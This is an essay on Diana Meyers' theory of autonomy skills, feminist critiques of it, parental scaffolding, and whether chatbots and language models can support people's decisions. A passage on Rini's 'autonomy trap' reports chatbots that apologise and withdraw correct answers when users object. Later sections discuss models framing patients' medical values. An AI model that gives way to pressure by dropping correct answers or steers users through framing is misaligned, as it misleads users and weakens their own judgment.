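Meyers prefers to improve the skills and see what women do with them. She predicts that women with well-developed skills will generally be less likely, in the long run, to submit to oppressive practices, though she doesn't guarantee it. Her hardest test case is female genital cutting. She thinks some women conclude that tradition, marriage or having children matters more to them than bodily integrity, and she isn't willing to say that such women never decide autonomously. She supports education programs that get women to use introspection and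 imagination. One program invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to empathize with women who had become infected and with families whose daughters had died. These programs leave the conclusion to the women, but they aren't entirely neutral, because the organizers chose whom the women would empathize with.

Autonomy skills don't guarantee emancipated choices, and Meyers accepts this. Readers who are certain that an obedient wife cannot be autonomous will see this limit as a serious defect. Meyers can still narrow the disagreement if oppression tends to damage the skills.

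### Self-trust and the use of the skills

Wald (2010), in *Barriers to Self-Rule*, compares Bill, who values helping the poor because his parents taught him compassion, with Judy, who was brought up to believe that women should obey their husbands. Most people doubt Judy's autonomy but not Bill's, even though both got their values from their parents. Stoljar would explain the difference by the content of the two values. Wald looks for the explanation in how each upbringing affects a person's ability to govern herself.

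Wald thinks theories like Frankfurt's can't provide one, since Judy's upbringing could have produced both the value and her endorsement of it. On Meyers' theory, autonomy is something a person does, so Wald can ask instead what might prevent Judy from doing it well.

His answer is a lack of self-trust, where self-trust means confidence in one's own feelings, judgments and ability to decide. He builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which is treating someone unfairly as a source of knowledge, for instance by believing her less because she is a woman. People who are regularly treated this way can stop believing themselves.

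Suppose Ruth's family had always told her that she was oversensitive and forgetful. She would still notice her heart sink when she read the job offer, but she would dismiss the feeling as one of her moods. She would remember enjoying the planning as acting ward manager but wonder whether she had made that up. She would ask a friend for advice and agree with it, then ask someone else and agree with that too. On the ward, where colleagues take her seriously, she might use the same abilities very well. Wald also discusses gaslighting, in which a manipulator gets someone to doubt her own perceptions.

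This explanation solves a problem with Stoljar's intuition. Wald notes that, as Stoljar words it, the intuition implies that a man who oppresses women because he accepts oppressive norms of femininity isn't autonomous either. Wald therefore restricts it to norms that oppress the person who holds them. The restriction is sensible, but it is hard to justify if false belief is what destroys autonomy, because the norm is just as false when the man believes it. The self-trust explanation can justify it, because the belief that women have poor judgment undermines a woman's confidence in her own decisions but not a man's.

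Some troubling cases involve no lack of self-trust. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the women of an Indian Sufi community, the Pirzadi, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they also say that it shows their modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Nothing in this description suggests self-doubt. Meyers would have to ask how well the women had used their skills, without assuming the answer.

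Too much self-trust can also be a problem. Lee borrows from Meyers the example of a "macho male" who overpowers and sometimes beats his wife, and respects himself for it. He trusts his judgment completely and never questions the role he has adopted from his society. Self-trust therefore helps a person use the skills only if it roughly matches the quality of her judgment. Benson holds that autonomous people regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer for what they do, and he similarly requires this confidence to rest on the evidence they have about themselves.

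Wald's argument strengthens Meyers' theory overall. It accounts for many of the cases that support the feminist intuition without a list of forbidden norms, and it adds a condition, self-trust, that Meyers' seven skills only partly cover. Self-nurturing includes trusting that one can carry on after a mistake, but a person also needs to trust herself enough to take her feelings and memories seriously.

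Even with this addition, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a woman who follows an oppressive norm has chosen it skilfully. Meyers says that trying to gauge someone's autonomy competency in a hospital or welfare office, where a decision may be urgent, would be almost comical. For those settings she recommends a test from Andrea Westlund's theory: whether the person can give sensible answers to questions and criticisms about her choice. Meyers would accept good answers as enough to protect the person from paternalism, but she doubts that autonomy always requires them, since a woman who is tongue-tied before a domineering husband may be sharp and self-critical when alone.

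### Skills without power

Marina Oshana thinks autonomy requires more than inner abilities. On her account, someone governs her own life when she has both the right and the actual power to oversee its most important choices and relationships. For this she needs some material self-sufficiency and enough security that nobody holds arbitrary power over her.

Oshana's most striking example is Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and judge who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work on women's rights. Few people seem to have better volitional skills. Yet Oshana holds that Ebadi fundamentally lacked autonomy because the Iranian state had taken away her livelihood and many of her political rights.

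Oshana says the same of many low-wage workers in the United States. To separate real threats to autonomy from ordinary insecurity, she asks whether the insecurity affects an important area of the person's life, such as career or family, how hard the person would have to struggle to challenge it, and what they would lose by doing so. A cleaner on Ruth's ward, for example, might be one paycheck away from losing her flat while her mother is ill. She uses all seven skills to work out that she wants to spend her evenings with her mother. But she can't refuse when her supervisor assigns her evening shifts, so her skills make no difference to where she spends her evenings.

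In Veltman and Piper's collection, Benson gives three answers to Oshana. First, critics of oppression can explain its wrongness in other ways, so they needn't claim that every victim has lost her autonomy. Depriving Ebadi of her profession was unjust even if she remained as self-governing as ever. Second, feminists have done much to show that the notion of autonomy has masculine and individualist associations, so it is odd to rest the whole case against oppression on it. Third, Oshana's standard would deny autonomy to a large part of humanity, including many people who clearly take responsibility for their own values and choices.

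Benson also makes a comparison that strongly supports the skills view. The laws that took away Ebadi's position left her defiant, but they may have made other Iranian women passive and unsure of their right to decide anything. A useful theory should distinguish Ebadi from these women. On Meyers' theory, the laws damaged these women's skills but not Ebadi's. Oshana has to say that they all lack autonomy for the same reason.

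Meyers said in a 2008 review of Oshana's book that her disagreement with Oshana over such cases is more than semantic, because it concerns how political goals relate to personal autonomy. In 2014 she added that philosophers design theories of autonomy to answer different questions. Oshana wants one theory to cover both leading a life of one's own and having social freedom and opportunity.

Separating those questions doesn't fully defend Meyers' view, because her definition of autonomy also requires acting on what one finds out. The cleaner discovers what she really wants but can't do it, so by that definition her autonomy competency isn't enough to make her autonomous in this matter.

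Meyers and Oshana still disagree about a supervisor who happens to be kind. If he gives the cleaner her evenings off, Meyers can say that the cleaner has done what she really wanted, while Oshana will say that she still depends on his good mood. Meyers seems right about that one decision, but Oshana seems closer to the truth about the direction of the cleaner's life, since nobody can make lasting plans around a favor that may end next month. This objection is the most damaging to the skills view, because better skills would help the cleaner less than a contract with fixed hours.

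Lee makes a related point about the macho male and the women in Luker's study. They may be equally unable to see through the norms they live by, but Lee finds it implausible that they equally lack autonomy, because the man's social position gives him better prospects, more freedom to act, and more respect for his decisions. He does have more power than the women, but he has never asked whether he wants to be the man he is, and Meyers herself says that he didn't adopt his role autonomously. It seems clearer to say that he has power but doesn't govern himself than to say that his power makes him more autonomous.

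### The charge of masculinity

Feminist critics have often argued that autonomy is a masculine ideal. Charles observes that many of them attacked a general picture of the self-sufficient, rational man without examining any particular theory of personal autonomy. She examines several theories, including Meyers', and concludes that feminists can't repair the concept.

Charles starts from two things that autonomy theorists emphasize, critical self-reflection and control over one's actions. On her view, people can't reflect critically on desires that are unconscious or that they can't articulate, so these theorists have to value reason over emotion and assume that people are fairly transparent to themselves and have a unified self. The demand for control also makes self-government a matter of regulating oneself. Charles thinks a theory without these assumptions would no longer be a theory of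 autonomy.

The complaint about reason and emotion has little force against Meyers. Ruth's deliberation begins with a feeling, and she learns more from that feeling than from calculating the rent. Meyers has also written about whether people exercise autonomy skills through their bodies and relationships as well as through conscious thought. She does not assume that people can discover what they want by introspection alone, since they also learn about themselves from their friends and from acting on their decisions. Some desires may still not be revealed by any of these methods.

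The complaint about control is more serious. Charles connects Meyers' programmatic autonomy with a "career self" and a unified narrative of a whole life. A man who decides at twenty to become a judge and becomes one easily fits the idea of a life plan, but the life of a woman who spends thirty years looking after her children, then a sick sister, then her grandchildren, without planning any of it, looks like a series of responses to other people's needs. If more women than men live like this, a theory that favors planned lives will tend to rate men as more autonomous. Meyers did rate most women lower than most men, and a critic may wonder whether the difference reflects the damage done by women's upbringing or a bias in her standard.

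Meyers can reply that a life plan may be just a rough outline built around one emotional tie, so a life of caring for others can be fully autonomous. The woman only needs to have asked herself whether she wants to live that way. That requirement doesn't seem especially masculine. Charles herself quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier on the many women who have struggled to keep a sense of their own values and goals when convention expected them to be only daughters, wives or mothers. Such women often begin to resist by asking what they want.

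Meyers goes beyond this, though. She denies that the capricious Stanley governs his life from day to day, and she requires an integrated personality for full autonomy. The seven skills don't imply that a well-governed life must have a consistent character. Charles' objection therefore counts against the ideal of personality that Meyers attached to the skills, and someone could give up that ideal and keep the skills.

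### People whose identities conflict

A person may also have a conflicted identity because of her position in society. Feminist philosophers call identity "intersectional" when it reflects several overlapping systems of oppression, such as those based on race, class, gender and sexuality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these systems can leave a person ambivalent, with conflicting preferences.

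Denise, for example, is a black police officer in a town where the police stop black residents without cause. She is loyal to both her fellow officers and the neighbors she grew up with. On patrol she feels like a traitor to her neighbors, and at home she defends colleagues whose conduct appalls her. By the standard of Meyers' 1989 book, she isn't fully autonomous, because the main parts of her personality don't combine freely and she condemns herself for each in turn.

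Yet Denise may have excellent autonomy skills. Jennifer, the lawyer who is merciless at work and gentle at home, has never noticed the gap between her two lives, whereas Denise compares hers every day. Unlike Stanley, who is indifferent to his swings, Denise cares about every part of her situation. She could end her conflict by ceasing to care about one side, but she would be giving up something she values just to be consistent. The police caused the conflict by treating her neighbors badly, so it seems wrong to count it as a defect in how she governs herself.

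Meyers' later work better accommodates someone like Denise. In a 2000 essay, she argued for a conception of authenticity that takes account of intersectional identity. By 2005 she was describing the authentic self as an "evolving collocation of attributes" that emerges as a person reflects, deliberates and acts. The attributes in a collocation needn't form a harmonious whole, so Denise's two loyalties can both belong to her authentic self, provided she has examined them and still holds them.

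Meyers also came to doubt that integration is a reliable sign of autonomy. Writing about genital cutting, she warned that a well-integrated, smoothly functioning self might need "rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul." Judy could be such a person if everyone she had ever known agreed that wives should obey. Her beliefs, feelings and habits would fit together because nothing had challenged them. She might still be less autonomous than Denise.

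This change lets the skills view avoid an implausible result, but integration was supposed to be the definite aim for judging how well someone uses the skills. If Meyers drops it, she needs another. The best candidate may be the capacity for self-correction, which she already included in the competency. It distinguishes Denise, who notices when her life goes against something she cares about, works out why, and changes what she can, from Martin, who ignores every sign of his own discontent. Self-correction is harder to judge in someone as contented as Judy, who may have noticed no problem because there is none, or because nobody taught her to look.

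## How relationships build and damage the skills

People learn to look critically at their own lives mostly from other people. A child needs their help to develop her inborn potential for autonomy into skills. The people around her can also discourage her from using skills she already has, and this can go on long after childhood.

### How parents teach the skills

In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice*, Meyers describes three ways parents can build the skills. They can model the skills, so that a child sees an adult admit to mixed feelings, ask a friend's advice or drop a plan that has gone wrong. They can give her chances to use the skills, ideally on decisions that matter to her but where a mistake would do little harm. And they can prompt her to use them by asking how she felt, what else she could do, or whether she still wants what she wanted last month.

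Ruth's thirteen-year-old niece, Nina, wants to give up the violin. Her father tells her that he kept playing football for two years after he stopped enjoying it, because he never asked himself why he was still going. He asks when she began to dread practicing. She thinks about it and says it was when her new teacher started entering her for competitions. They agree that she'll play for a term without competing and then decide for herself. If he had just refused because she'd regret it, or agreed because it's her violin, she would have learned little about making decisions.

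Sharon's father did something similar by not pushing her into tennis. Martin's parents gave him plenty of practice in working hard toward a goal but almost none in asking whether the goal was his own.

Any one of the three methods can fail without the others. If Nina's father asked about her feelings every evening but always made the decision himself, she might learn that feelings are something to report to an authority. A five-year-old whose parents leave every decision to her has opportunities she can't yet use. And a mother who tells her daughter to stand up for herself but gives way to her husband on everything models deference.

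In his chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Piper argues that parents can raise a daughter to be autonomous while also teaching her a feminist view of gender. Every parent teaches some values, so if this ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. He asks parents to teach the skills of autonomy and to present their view as a plausible one with strong reasons behind it, which the girl can judge for herself as her skills grow.

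Parents who believe that wives should obey their husbands could defend themselves the same way. Piper's reply doesn't exclude them, and on a value-neutral theory perhaps it shouldn't. But it is hard to teach a girl both that her judgment counts for less than a man's and that she should trust it when she assesses what her parents have told her.

### What girls and boys learn

Meyers started from Simone de Beauvoir's claim in *The Second Sex* that feminine upbringing encourages narcissism and altruism in women, and used 1980s social psychology to ask which skills this would damage. In Charles's reconstruction, a woman who worries a great deal about other people's opinions will struggle to hold to her own conclusions, and one with low self-esteem will struggle to recover from a mistake. According to Meyers, men who find it hard to discuss their feelings also come to distrust the relationships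 in which others could tell them something about themselves.

Meyers judged the damage to women worse, and their openness to influence was only part of the reason. Parents prepared boys for many public roles and girls for one subordinate role at home, so women had fewer life plans to choose from. Boys also had more freedom to explore, which gave them more practice in making informed decisions about particular matters. Meyers cited studies in which women put off career decisions until they knew whom they would marry and what their husbands would expect. A woman who does this may make many good decisions in the meantime, but she leaves the direction of her life to depend on a future husband's expectations.

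The ability to care for others can bring the same losses. Keller reports the criticism that girls learn to care in ways that curb their ambitions, make them depend too much on approval, and lead them to replace their own goals with other people's. The philosopher Sandra Bartky described an "epistemic and ethical lean", in which a woman who constantly supports a man comes to see events, and judge right and wrong, from his side. This can happen to an adult with good skills, in a loving relationship, without anybody intending it. Ruth, who agrees with whatever her father says in his kitchen, may be doing this.

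Even if the studies described men and women of the time correctly, they don't establish that upbringing caused the differences. Charles adds that Meyers seems to have had a fairly privileged household in mind, with a full-time mother raising her daughter for the same life. A girl whose mother worked in a factory may have learned other things. The link Meyers draws between traits and skills holds up better. If a man or woman has learned to fear disapproval, we can predict which skills they'll find hard to use.

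Meyers thought that raising girls the way parents had raised boys would make them more assertive at the cost of self-knowledge, so she did not recommend it. Piper lists this approach as one of three options for feminists. The others are to raise children without any idea that boys and girls should differ, and to teach girls a revised idea of femininity. On the skills view, parents could judge each option by which skills it would leave weak.

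### Causes of autonomy and parts of autonomy

In Meyers' causal theory of relational autonomy, a person who has learned the skills from others can use them wherever she goes. Constitutive theories instead count some relation to other people as part of autonomy itself.

Suppose Ruth spends a year working alone at a remote weather station. On the causal view, she can be as autonomous as she was before, because she has kept the skills her parents and friends taught her, although they may weaken. For Oshana, Ruth's autonomy depends on whether anyone still has arbitrary power over her, such as an employer who can leave her stranded.

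Westlund makes a different constitutive claim, which underlies the test that Meyers recommends for hospitals and welfare offices. On her view, an autonomous person is disposed to answer for the commitments she acts on when someone challenges them. The Deferential Wife lacks this disposition if she has nothing to say when a friend asks why her husband's interests always come before hers, and doesn't see why the question needs an answer. A wife who defers just as often, but takes the question seriously and can respond, may be autonomous. Westlund therefore doesn't need a list of forbidden choices. Ruth still has the disposition to answer for her commitments when she is alone at the weather station with nobody to question her.

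Benson, who defends a similar view, argues that autonomy is relational because we can't understand a person as ready to answer for her choices unless we think of her as someone who could take part in relationships where others criticize her. He adds that a woman who doubts herself too deeply to speak for her own decisions is less autonomous, but she keeps her equal moral worth and her full political rights.

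This disagreement affects whether anything could replace a relationship. If relationships only cause the skills, something else might cause them too, but if a relationship is part of autonomy, as a second singer is part of a duet, nothing else will do. Westlund's view lies in between, because it requires a person to be ready to answer others but doesn't require any particular person to be there asking.

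### Scaffolding

To build a skill, a helper has to do enough to keep the learner going but not so much that she doesn't learn. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" for this kind of help in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). They observed a tutor helping thirty children, aged three, four and five, build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone. If a child got stuck, she tried a spoken hint first and demonstrated the step only if the hint failed. She then adjusted how much help she gave based on whether the child succeeded. She spent much of her effort with the three-year-olds on keeping them interested, while the four-year-olds needed her to point out mistakes and the five-year-olds mostly wanted her to check what they had built.

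The study had no comparison group, so it describes a way of tutoring but doesn't show that this way works better than others. Janneke van de Pol, Monique Volman and Jos Beishuizen later made the idea more precise in *Scaffolding in Teacher–Student Interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research. They identified three features of scaffolding. The helper fits the help to what the learner can do at that moment, withdraws it gradually, and transfers responsibility for the task to the learner.

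Withdrawing help does not always transfer responsibility. Nina's father might stop asking about the violin because he is busy, and she might lose direction. He has transferred responsibility when she starts asking herself the questions he used to ask and decides when to ask them.

Scaffolding a decision about one's own life is harder than scaffolding a pyramid, because the tutor knew what the finished pyramid looked like. Nina's father doesn't know whether she really wants to stop playing. If he has already decided she should continue, a series of well-chosen hints will get her to agree with him while she believes she made up her own mind. Since he doesn't know the right answer, he can instead fit his help to how well she is using the skills, by noticing whether she has interpreted her dread, considered more than two options, and thought about how she might feel next year.

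### What studies of human helpers have found

Psychologists call parents autonomy-supportive when they take the child's point of view, offer choices and give reasons for rules. They call parents controlling when they use pressure, guilt or the withdrawal of affection to get their way. Martin's parents were controlling in this sense, however much they loved him. Researchers usually consider involvement and structure equally important parts of good parenting, and autonomy support doesn't mean leaving a child to herself. In an example from Child & Family Blog's *The Benefits of Autonomy-Supportive Care*, a parent doing a puzzle with a small child asks whether they should try a red or a blue piece next. This narrows the task to something the child can manage and still leaves her a choice.

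Annie Bernier, Stephanie Carlson and Natasha Whipple followed 80 children for *From External Regulation to Self-Regulation* (2010). They assessed how mothers behaved with their children at 12 to 15 months, then tested the children at 18 and 26 months on memory, impulse control and switching between tasks. Of the three aspects of mothering they assessed, support for the child's autonomy was the strongest predictor of the results at both ages, even after they allowed for the child's general cognitive ability and the mother's education. But they only observed the mothers' behavior, and a child who already controls herself well may be easier to give choices to.

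Across many studies, children whose parents support their autonomy tend to be happier, and children of controlling parents tend to be more distressed. Psychologists disagree about how general this is. Some think the benefits and costs are universal, while others think personality or culture can reduce or even cancel them. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) defend a middle position, "universalism without uniformity". Children differ in which practices they experience as supportive or controlling, and in how they cope with control. For example, when a father says "you decide," his confident daughter may feel trusted while her anxious brother feels left without help.

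Impulse control and well-being matter for autonomy, but they aren't the skills Meyers describes. A child with excellent impulse control could still grow up to be like Martin. To test Meyers' claim directly, researchers would have to find out whether children who had practice and prompting became adults who could tell what they really wanted, which is much harder to measure.

The Israeli psychologist Arie Nadler, who studied help between adults and between groups, distinguishes autonomy-oriented help, which gives the recipient tools to solve her own problem, from dependency-oriented help, which gives her the whole solution and can imply that she couldn't have found one. In four studies published in 2006, some with Israeli Arab students as recipients and Israeli Jews as helpers, Nadler and Samer Halabi examined when members of a lower-status group are willing to take help from a higher-status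 one. People who identified strongly with their group tended to be least receptive when they thought the difference in status could change and the help was dependency-oriented.

These studies measured whether people wanted the help, so they don't show which kind of help taught them more. They do suggest that who the helper is matters as well as what she does. Ruth might gladly let a friend write a difficult letter for her but resent her head nurse for doing the same.

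### What a program can supply

Much of what these helpers provide is information, questions and comments, and a program can produce all of these. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, illustrate how this might support someone's decision. A woman is considering health insurance for the next ten years and puts her chance of health problems at 20 percent. She scores each outcome by how much she would like it:

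| Option | Health problems | No health problems | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium plan | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic plan | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The expected score is the average of the two outcomes' scores, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. On these numbers she should go without insurance. But people tend to undervalue future benefits and misjudge risks, so the numbers may not reflect what she believes and cares about. If a doctor persuaded her that her chance of health problems was above about 54 percent, the premium plan would score highest. A friend who once fell ill without insurance might convince her that 0 is far too high a score for that outcome. If she changed it to minus 20, the expected score for no insurance would drop to 4 and the basic plan would score highest, even at a 20 percent risk.

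A program could supply the doctor's correction, and Kempt and colleagues cite evidence that charts and interactive displays help people grasp probabilities. It could also supply accounts from people who fell ill uninsured, much as novels and acquaintances supply material for memory skills in Meyers' theory. The woman still has to judge how bad falling ill without insurance would be for her. Kempt and colleagues count assistance as support when it helps her fill in the table, and contrast this with removing options or changing the payoffs. They also warn that an automated system could fill in the table for her, using a profile of what people like her tend to prefer. They expect human design and oversight to correct biased algorithms, but someone less confident of this will trust the program's numbers less.

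A program can also easily ask a prompting question such as "When did you start to dread practicing?", and if Nina answers honestly she may learn as much as she did from her father. It can comment on her answers too, though with less information to draw on. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) points out that a human assistant has her own position and context, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's context. Ruth's friend noticed how animated Ruth became about her students because the friend was in the room and could compare what she saw with her own memories of Ruth. An assistant that has only Ruth's description of the problem will probably miss whatever she has missed, though with access to years of her messages it might notice the same pattern her friend did, or one that her friends had missed.

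Schiller and colleagues also discuss a proposed definition under which an assistant does what its user expects and avoids surprising her. That is sensible for booking a table but would be a poor rule for giving advice, because the most useful thing Ruth heard was something she didn't expect.

### Recognition and answerability

People also give one another recognition, which in philosophy means treating someone as a person whose feelings and judgments count. A woman whose family has always dismissed her perceptions may recover her self-trust when a colleague takes them seriously. His belief gives her a reason to believe herself partly because he could have dismissed her too. If a program agrees with every user, its agreement gives her no evidence about her judgment. A program that disagreed when she was wrong would give her better evidence. Whether its agreement would count as recognition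 is disputable, since she would learn that her reasoning was sound without anybody having respected her.

Nina's father can hold her answerable because he has a stake in what she does. He pays for the lessons and may be disappointed, and she can demand reasons from him in return. Kempt and colleagues point out that a user can't properly blame a machine for its mistakes, and that machines lack agency and interests of their own. They also think a program has no concept of its user as a person, since it extrapolates from her preferences and other people's without judging her character. On this view, when a chatbot produces the sentence "Why did you do that?", it isn't demanding an answer and the user doesn't owe one.

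Westlund's theory makes autonomy depend on a person's readiness to answer, and a question can exercise this readiness whoever or whatever it comes from. Someone who reads a powerful argument against her way of life may feel that she has to answer it, even if the philosopher who wrote it died centuries ago. A program's objection could work in the same way if she took it seriously.

The reply seems right about practice, but practising with a program is unusually easy. Nina can close the window when a question becomes uncomfortable without letting anyone down. Someone who had only ever answered for herself this way might do badly at a family lunch where relatives were angry with her and she had to see them again the next week.

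### The autonomy trap

In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (2023), Rini argues that obedient chatbots could damage their users' autonomy, by which she means the Kantian capacity to govern one's choices by reasons. Her idea of autonomy is narrower than Meyers' but overlaps with it.

Her argument begins with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched boys playing marbles in the early 1930s. Younger boys treated the rules as commands from older children or adults and kept getting them wrong. Boys who took part in making and revising the rules followed them much better. Piaget concluded that one-way authority holds autonomy back. He thought autonomy grows out of reciprocity, in which people make demands on one another and have to work out rules together.

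Rini takes from Piaget the idea that authority also harms the person who has it. Someone who never has to justify her orders can act on any whim, and she gradually loses the habit of checking her impulses against reasons. Small children therefore tempt their parents into petty dictatorship, and a wise parent gives up authority step by step as the child becomes able to argue back. This scaffolding protects the parent's autonomy as well as building the child's.

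Rini thinks chatbots pose a similar danger. They seem enough like people that using them feels like giving someone orders, but their makers have commercial reasons to keep them agreeable. Rini describes chatbots of the time that apologized and withdrew correct answers when a user objected. Unlike children, chatbots don't grow up and start to resist. People who spend years giving such orders may come to act more on impulse and less on reasons. In Meyers' terms, they would lose practice in hearing criticism and questioning their first reactions.

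Piaget's observations of children playing marbles support the claim that children learn self-government by making rules together, but they don't show that adults lose it by giving orders. Head chefs and ship's captains give orders all day, and many of them govern their lives well, perhaps because they also answer to their employers and to people at home. If so, the danger depends on how much of a person's conversation is with things that always comply. People also command calculators without harm. Rini can answer that a calculator doesn't resemble a person, but then her claim depends on how strongly users respond to a chatbot's resemblance to one, which only studies of users could settle. Companies could also build chatbots that disagree more, but they may not keep doing so if they lose customers.

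As a remedy, Rini proposes that users treat chatbots, at least some of the time, as if they were autonomous, by asking for their opinions, inviting disagreement and taking their arguments seriously. She compares this with Kant's argument that we shouldn't abuse a dog because cruelty makes us callous toward people, though she wants users to protect themselves rather than others.

One objection is that companies build chatbots to influence customers, so a user who takes a chatbot's arguments seriously makes herself easier to manipulate. Rini replies that we already deal with salespeople this way, treating them as reasoners and asking them to justify what they say while staying on guard. She admits that it takes a kind of faith to trust that bad motives will come out in the argument. That faith is reasonable for someone with Sharon's skills. But the remedy requires the skill that the trap is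 supposed to erode, because a person with weak skills is more likely to accept a smooth justification and is also the least likely to invite disagreement in the first place.

### Whether to automate relationships

Kempt and colleagues conclude that people who want autonomy shouldn't automate their relationships, though automation elsewhere can benefit autonomy. They support the second claim mainly with the case of a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community. She is inclined to have an abortion because she isn't emotionally or financially able to raise a child, but she fears that her family and most of her friends would reject her for even considering it. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, make a financial plan, and find out about clinics and safety.

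Relationships normally supply the help that Meyers says people need, but this woman's relationships are the reason she can't think freely. She has no wise friend to ask, so the fair comparison is between the chatbot and having no one to talk to, and by that standard it could do her a great deal of good. A critic of automation can accept this and still worry about people who do have friends. Asking a friend takes courage, and the friend may be busy, shocked or indiscreet. A chatbot is always available, so someone could stop asking friends without ever deciding to replace them.

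Kempt and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers, such as Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, are more optimistic about relationships with machines. The lack of interests they cite does limit friendship with a machine, but it may also let the pregnant woman speak freely, because the chatbot has no place in her community and nothing to gain from her decision. However, the chatbot's maker does have interests, and she can't easily tell whether these have influenced the advice.

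If she decides to have the abortion, she'll need someone to drive her to the clinic, and perhaps someone to sit with her afterward. If she wants the next girl in her town to be able to talk openly about such a decision, she'll need the interpersonal skills Meyers describes and other women willing to speak up with her. A chatbot could help her work out what to say to those women.

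## Deciding for someone, supporting a decision and building a skill

An assistant can help a woman prepare for public meetings by writing her speeches, going over her notes before each meeting for as long as she likes, or coaching her until she can prepare alone. Each kind of help affects her skills differently.

Writing the speech for her is substitution, in which the helper uses the skill and the person receives the result. Going over her notes every time is standing support, which improves a person's decisions or actions while it lasts and has no planned end. Coaching is scaffolding, which the helper fits to the learner and withdraws as she improves.

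### Naming a feeling with help

Suppose Ruth, the nurse with two weeks to answer a job offer, tells an assistant that her heart sank when she read it and that she doesn't know why.

The assistant might tell Ruth that she feels guilty about leaving her father, as many people who care for a parent do. That would be substitution. The reply may well be true, but Ruth hasn't compared guilt with the other possibilities, and she may act on the reply even if it is wrong.

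Ruth could instead keep a short diary in the program and have it list the evenings when her mood dropped and what she had been doing. She sees that most of them came after she rehearsed telling her father, and none after she talked about the new ward. She draws the conclusion herself, and she finds the list so useful that she decides to keep the diary for good, which makes it standing support. *Recomposing the Will* (Hall, Johansson and de Leon, 2013) proposes using sensors and computers in a similar way, called computer-mediated extrospection, which builds on the familiar practice of monitoring one's own behavior to learn about oneself.

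An assistant that helped Ruth build the skill would ask her at what point the sinking feeling came. If she were stuck, it would offer a few possible names for the feeling and ask how she could tell which one fitted. The next time something troubled her, it would ask only what she felt. After some months she would ask herself these questions on the drive home, without the assistant.

We can't always classify help by reading a transcript. "Could it be guilt?" is substitution if Ruth takes it as the answer, and scaffolding if she checks it and comes up with her own suggestions next time. We also have to classify help separately for each skill. The diary's list replaces Ruth's remembering but supports her introspection. Nearly all support for one skill involves substitution for another, so it would be unreasonable to object to all substitution.

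Several philosophers argue that a helper who cares about Ruth's autonomy doesn't always have to prefer scaffolding. They think that people who treat standing support as a second best for those who can't learn misunderstand how people govern their lives.

### Working out values with other people

Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, discuss the rule that doctors need a patient's informed agreement before treating her. They use the word "scaffolded" more broadly than it is used above. They include temporary supports, like training wheels, but much of the support they defend is permanent, like a buttress.

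Doctors usually try to protect a patient's autonomy by giving her the facts and keeping other influences away. Wilkinson and Levy think this is a mistake, because people can't fully work out their values alone. Someone may be committed to equality without knowing whether it requires equal incomes or only equal chances. She fills in the details by watching and talking to people she thinks share her values. Likewise, a patient may be sure she values her independence but not know whether a year of exhausting treatment would preserve or sacrifice it. If she has to decide alone, she may act on values she hasn't fully worked out.

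They go further and claim that other people can be part of a person's thinking, as well as a source of advice. The crew of a large ship can bring it into port even though no member knows everything this requires. Couples do something similar when one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the bills.

This stronger claim is harder to accept for values than for birthdays. A husband who misremembers a birthday is wrong whatever his wife thinks, but if her values are partly in her friends' heads, it is unclear how her friends could be wrong about them. Wilkinson and Levy answer that deference has a limit. A person knows without help that she values equality, and any more precise version of that value has to develop naturally from her values as a whole. She can therefore reject a friend's interpretation that doesn't fit the rest of what she cares about, though she needs some skill at introspection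 and reasoning to notice the mismatch. The case for standing support requires only that most people decide better with others, so it doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

Their main example is a recently divorced 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that hasn't spread. After explaining the options, her doctor asks whether she has found it helpful to talk through big decisions with anyone. If the woman prefers to decide alone, the doctor asks whether she consults anyone about smaller matters and, if she does, encourages her to do the same now. The doctor also asks what the woman wants from her, which might be only the facts, help working out her priorities, a recommendation, or a decision. Wilkinson and Levy compare the doctor to a walking guide, who carries much of the load for one walker and shows another a route on the map. The patient can refuse any of this help.

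When a patient's family may be making a decision for her, doctors sometimes ask whether she would have chosen the same without their influence. Wilkinson and Levy reject this test because a good conversation often changes a decision too. They ask instead what kind of influence the family has and what it means in the patient's life. The people she relies on must respect her enough to listen to her, so a husband who sulks until his wife agrees does not meet this condition. But they admit that doctors rarely know patients well enough to judge this, and they call for research on rules of thumb for doctors.

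### Language models and informed consent

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose giving patients a language model as one of these supports. The patient would first discuss her goals with her doctor. She could then talk to the model at home for as long as she liked, or not use it at all. The model would report her questions and anything she seemed not to understand, and the doctor would go through the report with her before accepting her consent. Patients often hold back questions they consider trivial because they don't want to waste a doctor's time, and they might ask the model instead.

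The proposal is riskier when the program helps a patient clarify her values. It might ask her how many months of good health she would give up for an extra year of life. The question assumes that she should trade one for the other, and an example in the next question might suggest how much to trade. Allen and colleagues worry that such framing could settle matters that the patient should settle for herself by making the choice. They add that doctors also frame questions, and that a hospital can record and audit a program's framing more easily than a doctor's habits. *Accountability for large language models in health care* contains the objection that a confident tone and orderly presentation make framing more powerful, and that patients can't tell an authoritative answer from an accurate one. Both points seem right. An audit may help the hospital find a slant, but it doesn't help a patient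 recognize one as she reads the answers.

It would also be hard to tell whether the program had steered anybody. If patients who used it chose differently from other patients, the program may have pushed them, or they may have understood their options better. Allen and colleagues suggest checking whether a patient's choice is stable and fits the values she stated earlier, and whether she can explain it in her own terms. A patient who had picked up her values from the program's questions could pass all these checks, unless her doctor had asked about her values before she used the program.

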